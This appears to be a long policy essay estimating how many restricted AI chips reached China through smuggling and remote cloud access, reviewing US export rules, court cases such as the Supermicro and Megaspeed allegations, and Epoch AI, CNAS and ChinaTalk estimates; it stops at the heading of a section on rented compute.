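# Whether chip smuggling and remote cloud access leak enough computing power to matter for catastrophic AI risk

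## What counts as a leak, and what it would mean for it to matter

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips. A developer trains a large model by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, and then needs many more to serve the finished model to users. This computing power is called compute. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China, but Chinese firms have continued to use them. Smugglers bring some chips into China in breach of the export rules. Chinese users also get remote access to chips over a network, usually as paying customers of a data centre abroad. Leakage is the compute that restricted users obtain by smuggling or remote access despite US controls on direct sales to them.

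For people who worry about an AI catastrophe, leaks of computing power matter for more than trade policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes several dangers of advanced AI. It could unsettle nuclear deterrence, help malicious actors build biological weapons, entrench a police state, or escape human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned above all with loss of control, but they point out that the halt they propose would help against the other dangers too. The halt works largely through chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would find the existing chips, track new ones and cap the size of training runs. If each of these catastrophes requires a large stock of advanced chips, whoever controls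 the chips can prevent them all without having to guess which one is the real threat.

The argument for chip controls assumes that every route to catastrophe requires a lot of compute, and that the controls can keep compute from the people they target. Leakage is an objection to the second assumption. The first may also be wrong, because some harms may take so little compute that no chip control would prevent them. Better enforcement can reduce smuggling, but it can't stop someone from causing harm with a few legally bought chips.

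### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early statement of the case for controlling chips. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them easier to govern. They are detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable, meaning that a seller can withhold them. They are also quantifiable, and very few companies can make them.

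The last property matters most. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, whichever firm designed them. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon. China's Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, which produced roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes that chain's limits to controls on chipmaking equipment and reports that China's leading chipmaker is stuck at a process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Epoch AI's *AI chips* listing for October 2026 estimates that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has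 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

A near-monopoly on chip production, though, gives nobody control over chips that have already left the factory. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Sastry and colleagues list diversion and evasion among the limits of their approach. Diversion is the step at which chips leave their declared buyer or destination. They also list progress in algorithms, which lets developers do more with the same chips, and narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda for a possible halt, warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, after which the concentrated supply chain would no longer provide leverage.

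### The US controls from October 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, justified the existing chip controls by China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. Anyone who hopes to use these controls to prevent an AI catastrophe is therefore relying on a policy designed for great-power rivalry, which US officials have loosened when the rivalry seemed to require it.

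The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and items bound for supercomputers in China. McGuire writes that, in practice, the rule put Nvidia's A100 and any chip at least as capable off limits. Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed within the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The chips could still do the arithmetic that AI models require, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

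A year later, BIS changed the rule to measure a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Applications to ship to China faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia then released the H20, another chip weakened to stay within the limits.

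Policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited how much compute most of them could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April, but in August it approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December 2025 it announced sales of the H200, which by McGuire's comparison has more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews licence applications for chips of that class case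 by case, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the product's US volume.

The last step before the summer came on 31 May 2026, when BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The retreat from the Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether it did. BIS did not ask legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*).

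This history makes leakage hard to measure, because what counts depends on the rules at the time. An H20 smuggled into China in May 2025 is leakage, but the same model bought under licence that autumn is not, and neither is a chip that Huawei made at home. By McGuire's account, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. That was evasion in the ordinary sense, but Huawei neither smuggled finished chips nor rented them, so the dies count as part of China's own supply.

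### Why smuggling was illegal and renting mostly was not

The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind all these rules, gives BIS power over goods, software and technology when someone sends them out of the United States, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That power clearly covers smuggling a controlled chip, whether the exporter ships it directly or a middleman in a third country sends it on. It is less clear that it covers renting out access to one. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company providing computational capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the service lies outside the export regulations and the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. BIS made an exception for providers who knew that the service would directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons. It issued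 further opinions in 2011 and 2014, and according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), it has not read its powers as covering cloud services since the 2009 opinion.

BIS narrowed the exception somewhat in a policy statement of 13 May 2025 (BIS 2025). A company that supplied chips to a cloud provider, or an American who helped with training, might need a licence if they knew that the resulting model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement did not extend this requirement to training ordinary commercial models.

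As a result, the rules treated renting a chip differently from owning one. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive a controlled chip, but not to rent time on the same chip from a Singaporean firm. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Chinese firms could also legally rent chips inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export.

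The US government knew about the remote-access gap in the controls for years, and BIS asked for comments on it in 2023. The Centre for the Governance of AI replied in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a blanket ban would be premature, since a provider can monitor rented compute and cut it off at any stage. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, judged the problem "likely minimal" while the performance gap between China and the rest of the world remained relatively small. That performance gap is no longer small. McGuire puts the best American chips at about five times the power of Huawei's best, so a Chinese developer now has much more to gain from renting.

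Tan notes that BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports bound for foreign data centres but did not. Tan suggests it may have held back because rental gives US intelligence a view of Chinese developers, keeps customers for American firms, and lets the US threaten restrictions later. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* rejects the word "loophole", arguing that controlling remote access would depart from a long-standing reading of the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026).

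BIS instead used its existing powers to issue a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Renting before that date was only "mostly" legal, partly because of the weapons exceptions and partly because BIS now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about those arrangements contestable.

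### Measuring compute

A smuggled H20 and a rented Blackwell differ greatly in computing power, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how much leaks. Estimates usually use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after the Nvidia chip that developers used most widely in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, at most, by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the count leaves out speed-ups from skipping zeros.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, while IAPS cites reports of 670,000 H100e rented.

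US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations, so the TPP is about the same. For most chips, H100e and TPP therefore give similar rankings, and one converts easily into the other. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000, or about 1.3 H100e. Both measures come from specification sheets, so chips with equal scores can perform quite differently in practice, for instance if one has slower memory.

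Training runs need a different unit, because a run uses chips for a period of time. Developers count the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Take one H100 at about 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, and run it for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

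1 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or half as many for twice as long. The H100's speed of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic, and a developer who trains in 8-bit could get up to double the total. The formula's assumption that all the chips work on one run is a more serious problem for estimates of leakage, because a national total of smuggled chips may be spread among dozens of buyers who cannot or do not want to pool them.

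### Four tests of whether a leak matters

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that different dangerous activities need different amounts of compute. The number of leaked chips that would matter therefore depends on the route to catastrophe, and four tests cover the main cases.

The absolute test is whether the leaked chips could train a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time. Applying it means putting the leaked chips into the formula and comparing the result with the compute for a frontier training run. McGuire reports that this compute has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, so a stock of chips that is large enough one year can be too small the next.

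The relative test is whether the leak changes a rival's position enough to defeat restraint, meaning a decision by one or more developers or states to slow or limit AI development. A government considering a slowdown will want to know how fast its rival could catch up, and leaked chips matter to the extent that they shorten that time. The leak should be compared with everything else the rival has, including domestic chips and licensed imports. If the rival could have overtaken the restrained party anyway, the leak did not cause restraint to fail.

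Under the concealment test, which applies to an international agreement, a leak matters if it could hide a forbidden project. The relevant quantity is hidden compute, meaning chips whose location or use is unknown to inspectors. How much hidden compute matters depends on what the agreement forbids, and the amount can be very small. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval above 10^22, and allow no more than 16 H100e together outside monitored facilities. Smuggled chips are a greater worry here than rented ones, because inspectors can question a rented chip's owner.

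Conversely, under the floor test, leakage doesn't matter if a route to catastrophe needs so little compute that the people involved could get enough without it. The most likely cases involve open-weight models, because someone else has already paid for the training and anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.

A leak can pass the absolute test but fail the relative one. Suppose, as an invented example, that one Chinese developer smuggles in 40,000 H100s and that a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the chips could finish the run in about 72 days, so the leak passes the absolute test. But if China already has the equivalent of 2 million H100s from legal sources, the leak adds only 2%. It then fails the relative test, because a US slowdown that was tolerable before the smuggling is almost certainly tolerable after it.

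The same 40,000 smuggled chips would give a different result if the frontier run took 10^27 FLOP and China had only 20,000 H100e of its own. The smuggled chips would need nearly two years to complete the run, by which time the frontier would have advanced, but they would triple the country's compute. The leak would then fail the absolute test but might well pass the relative one.

In either setting, the same chips would cross a 10^24 limit in under a day, so they easily pass the concealment test if inspectors do not know where they are. If the danger is a small group running a downloaded model on eight chips, the 40,000 smuggled chips make no difference.

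## How to estimate the number of smuggled chips

The absolute, relative and concealment tests each require a rough count of the chips smuggled into China. No customs office records them, so researchers infer the number from chips that go missing from the legitimate supply chain and chips that traders offer for sale inside China. Court cases give the firmest quantities, so every recent estimate relies on them, although prosecutors have so far proved very little of what they allege.

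### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send the company's servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, directed by the defendants, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and often delivered them through Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

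The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. Prosecutors expressly place a smaller amount in China, at least $510 million worth of servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, that most of the servers the company ordered ended up there. An estimate of what arrived could reasonably start anywhere between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

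Prosecutors say the group fooled inspectors with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real machines. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, after the real equipment had allegedly left. In December 2025, before a US Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. If that is what happened, a count of servers in a warehouse is weak evidence that the chips are still there.

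One defendant, Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement covers four counts and requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is good evidence that the diversion took place, but no court has yet had to decide how many servers reached China.

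### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, a business that US rules allowed. Thairath Online reports, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which the United States has never let Nvidia sell to China. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found servers holding about 86,000 processors.

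That leaves about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. Nobody has shown publicly where they went. Some may have been in storage or in transit, or may have arrived after Nvidia's count. But Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had also noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, and that Singapore's government has confirmed an investigation.

Prosecutors made their first detailed allegation about Megaspeed on 8 December 2026, when they unsealed a new version of the Supermicro indictment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the new indictment adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of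 Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation against the company to date. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly financed the purchases and used his own companies as a front. Shao too is a fugitive, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

The new indictment gives one quantity, an alleged request to order more than 1,000 servers. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a digest of the indictment and news reports, Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, and Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order the servers through a Japanese company instead. At the usual eight processors per server, the order would contain a little over 8,000 processors. The charge supports the suspicion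 that Megaspeed took part in smuggling, but this number is too small to explain the 50,000 missing processors.

Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible census would narrow the estimates below more than any other single piece of evidence, because the missing processors make up such a large part of the known cases.

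### Smaller cases and procurement records

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip. They allege that 74 of the servers, or 57%, entered China, according to EconoTimes. The case is small, at perhaps 600 processors, but it is one of the few with figures for both what smugglers tried to move and what arrived.

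American cases show the same gap between attempts and deliveries. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which 400 A100s allegedly reached China through a fake property company, while officers stopped a shipment of ten supercomputers and another of 50 H200s. In another case, three men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. A supplier's compliance checks blocked that order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. An estimate based on orders would have included more than a thousand servers that never left the seller.

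Procurement contracts and trade data provide a different kind of evidence. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, searched both. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. One of the contracts it lists is for four A100s for a state telecommunications institute, from a supplier that Nvidia had not authorised. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

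C4ADS warns that these findings almost certainly understate the volume, since they include only chips that public documents mention by name. Even so, $13.4 million would buy only about 500 H100s, and the Supermicro case is nearly 200 times as large. The records are better evidence of how widely restricted chips circulate than of how many there are. Some of the university purchases may not be leakage, because an A100 that entered China legally before October 2022 can still be resold there in 2025.

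### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate starts from a database of twelve cases alleged in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts Epoch knew had failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. The other ten cases range from a student carrying six chips to a firm called Aperia with about 10,000. Some rest on court records and others on press interviews with brokers who gave only a first name. One of the better-established cases, involving a company called Hao Global, rests on a plea agreement and covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the total.

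These cases could overstate smuggling, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. They could also understate it, because most smugglers presumably escape notice. Epoch AI corrects for both in what it calls the diversion estimate. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and arrived ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that shows up in known cases. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times the discounted case total.

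To calculate the discount, Epoch AI treats each large case separately. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, its range runs from none of the 50,000 missing chips to all of them. It then subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate reporting in general.

The detection rate is much harder to pin down, because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI borrows from other hidden crimes: authorities detect roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling. Customs officers who seize one parcel of drugs learn little about earlier parcels, but investigators who catch a company falsifying its orders can go back through its records and find the earlier shipments. Epoch AI settles on a median of 25%, with a 90% interval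 from 10% to 80%. (A footnote to the same estimate gives the upper end as 60%, which would raise the bottom of the range somewhat.)

Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. The median diversion estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

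### Counting the sellers

A second model estimates the same number using evidence from inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and traders advertise openly. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

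Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already turned reporting of this kind into an estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI adapts their method:

smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips that pass through vendors

Epoch AI estimates that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips in 2024, and that a typical vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 that year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, which reporters are unlikely to notice, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 145,000 chips. This is only a rough check on the full simulation, which gives a higher figure because a few very large vendors raise the average.

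Between April and July 2025, the United States also blocked sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Chinese firms had been buying legally, and demand for smuggled chips rose. The *Financial Times* reported sales of more than $1 billion in that period, including almost $400 million by one reseller, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI therefore assumes vendors in those months could sell at rates of up to 40,000 chips a year. It also widens the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because reporters counted them less often in 2025. Over both years, the resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

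The input that worries me least is the number of vendors.

Two newspapers separately counted the vendors selling smuggled chips and got similar figures. The number of chips each vendor sold is far less certain. The top of Epoch AI's range for 2024 is nearly 60 times the bottom, and the estimate is based largely on what traders told reporters about their own sales.

### Blending the two models

Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a user, so the two models should give the same answer. Their ranges overlap widely. Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their draws, with more weight on the diversion model because indictments tie it to specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

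The median is higher than one might expect from the weights, which would place it closer to 530,000 than to 700,000. Both distributions have a long upper tail, and an average of two draws includes an extreme value from the tail more often than a single draw does, which raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very high draw from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other.

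The narrower interval is right only if the two models measure the same quantity with independent errors. If one of them is wrong, the interval is too narrow. Picking one model at random for each draw would instead give a median between 530,000 and 700,000 and a 90% interval from roughly 200,000 to roughly 2 million. The choice of method affects the ends of the range much more than the median.

### How CNAS and ChinaTalk compare

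CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024 only. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, took over the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI set the estimates side by side, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
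| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ more in the assumed power of the chips than in their number. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67% and counts more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

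The estimates share methods and data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI's resale model takes its structure and several of its ranges from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure. Both later estimates also draw on the Supermicro charges. ChinaTalk reports that its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the charges became public. If the CNAS ranges for vendor sales are badly wrong, or if far fewer Supermicro servers reached China than prosecutors believe, more than one estimate will be wrong in the same direction.

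### How much the detection rate matters

The table uses a few divisions to show most of what drives the diversion estimate, starting from three versions of the case total. The first accepts every allegation and comes to 282,000 H100e. The second applies the middle of Epoch AI's discounts. It assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived, then subtracts a fifth of the total for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 153,000 H100e. The third is deliberately strict. It counts only the ten smaller cases and the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors expressly place in China (about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate). It excludes Megaspeed's chips and also subtracts a fifth for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 47,000 H100e.

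| Detection rate | All allegations | Middle discounts | Strict discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 470,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 | 59,000 |

The middle column is close to Epoch AI's simulated diversion estimate of 530,000 (interval 180,000 to 1.6 million). The answer changes by a factor of eight across the detection range, but by less than a factor of two between face value and the middle discounts. Better evidence on whether particular servers arrived would help, but the larger uncertainty is about cases that nobody has found.

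The strict column is probably too low, because it defines known cases narrowly but uses detection rates meant for a broad definition. If Megaspeed's chips don't count until a court has traced them, the assumed detection rate should be lower too. With a detection rate of 10%, the strict total is 470,000 H100e, which is not far from the usual estimates.

The resale model offers a partial check on the detection rate. If 700,000 H100e reached China and the discounted cases cover 153,000 of them, investigators and reporters have found about 22%, close to the 25% that Epoch AI based on tax evasion and fraud. But the resale model's interval is wide enough to fit any detection rate from about 7% to 67%, so it makes the 80% figure look unlikely but does little to rule out 10%.

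### Errors that distort the count

The easiest mistake is to count a chip twice, once when it is diverted from the supply chain and again when it is resold in China. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion in sales reported by the *Financial Times* amounted to about 44,000 H100e. Many of these chips may already be among the 282,000 H100e from known cases, so adding the two figures to get 326,000 could overstate the total. The sales took place between April and July 2025, and $510 million worth of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China during some of those weeks. The traders in the report often sold Supermicro machines, but they also sold Dell and Asus machines, so the overlap is probably partial. Epoch AI avoids double counting by modeling diversion and resale separately and averaging the results.

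The December 2026 indictment also raises the question of whether the two largest cases, which Epoch AI had treated as separate, overlap. The servers that Sun allegedly ordered through a Japanese company would probably not appear among Megaspeed's own imports, so they may add to the known total. Either way, the correction is small, because a thousand servers come to at most about 20,000 H100e, or 7% of the case total.

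Treating a chip count as a count of H100 equivalents (H100e) can cause a larger error. An A100 is worth about 0.3 H100e and a B200 about 2.5, so 100,000 smuggled chips could be worth 30,000 H100e or 250,000. ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would prefer the best chips available. Epoch AI accounted for the A100s in the same estimate and got 103,000 H100e.

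Dollar figures must also be converted into numbers of chips. Prosecutors valued the Supermicro servers but did not say how many chips were in them, so Epoch AI assumed that half were B200s to reach its estimate of 141,000 H100e. At the prices its database implies, $2.5 billion would buy about 100,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s, and nearly 170,000 if all were B200s. Smuggled chips can also sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so $1 billion of sales there represents fewer chips than $1 billion of purchases from Supermicro.

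The 660,000 H100e is a stock that accumulated over two years, with about 480,000 added in 2025, the second year. Treating the stock as a yearly rate would overstate the 2025 flow by more than a third, while comparing that flow with another country's accumulated chips would understate the leak. The yearly medians of 159,000 and 480,000 add up to 639,000, slightly less than the estimated total of 663,000, which is normal when adding skewed distributions. None of the estimates subtracts chips that have since broken down.

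### Nvidia's view

Nvidia has long doubted that smuggling is a serious problem. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent years insisting that there was no evidence of it. According to Inquisitr, Huang told lawmakers in early December 2026 that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips, but promised to find out whether it had. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut in May 2026 that unlawful diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement was rigorous and effective.

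These statements give no alternative estimate. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, because evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales. Sun's guilty plea is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there isn't any evidence of smuggling. Nvidia's position on Megaspeed is stronger, because a gap between imports and an inventory does not show where the missing chips went.

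Without Nvidia's support, each smuggled chip may provide less computing, but that doesn't suggest that fewer chips arrived. ChinaTalk also questions how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters without Nvidia's help, though it leaves open whether other engineers could repair them. Buyers in China, however, have been paying well above the manufacturer's price, which they probably wouldn't keep doing if the chips regularly failed.

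### The flow in 2026

The published estimates stop at the end of 2025, and there is little evidence from after that. Prosecutors brought several new cases in the autumn of 2026. Constantin reports charges against a California man over $300 million worth of servers, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. Such investigations usually take years, a lawyer who specialises in export enforcement told Gerut, so charges brought in one year mostly concern earlier shipments. The new cases therefore don't show that smuggling surged in 2026.

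New charges over old shipments should not raise the estimate by much either, because Epoch AI's figure already includes an allowance for cases not yet found, and these are presumably some of them. Together with the Taiwanese servers and the Japanese orders, the autumn cases might add 30,000 to 60,000 H100e to the known total, if none of them overlap. This should mainly raise the detection rate. Dividing the increase by a detection rate of 25% would add 120,000 to 240,000 H100e to the estimate, but it would presumably count chips that the allowance already covers.

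A few pieces of evidence suggest that smuggling has continued. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 Blackwell chips was running in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the system to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte believed it had since sent the same customer more small shipments, according to Faisal's *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (2026). After Nvidia barred Megaspeed from buying its chips in June 2025, Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of them, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Those imports show that Nvidia's ban did not cut Megaspeed off, but they are not evidence that the chips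 went on to China.

Epoch AI considers it unclear whether smuggling will grow or shrink. It notes that the break-up of several large smuggling operations may reduce the flow of chips, and that the United States has loosened its export controls on paper. But China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again, which left Chinese firms short of a legal alternative. The Blackwell chips that smugglers' customers most want also remain off limits.

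Without a measured rate of smuggling, the best available approach is to try several rates. If smugglers moved as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year. At half that rate it would reach about 900,000, and at double the rate about 1.6 million. Smuggled compute could hold steady even if the number of chips fell, because newer chips are more powerful. The 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 averaged about 1.7 H100e each. About 190,000 B200s would provide the same compute.

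## How to estimate the compute rented abroad

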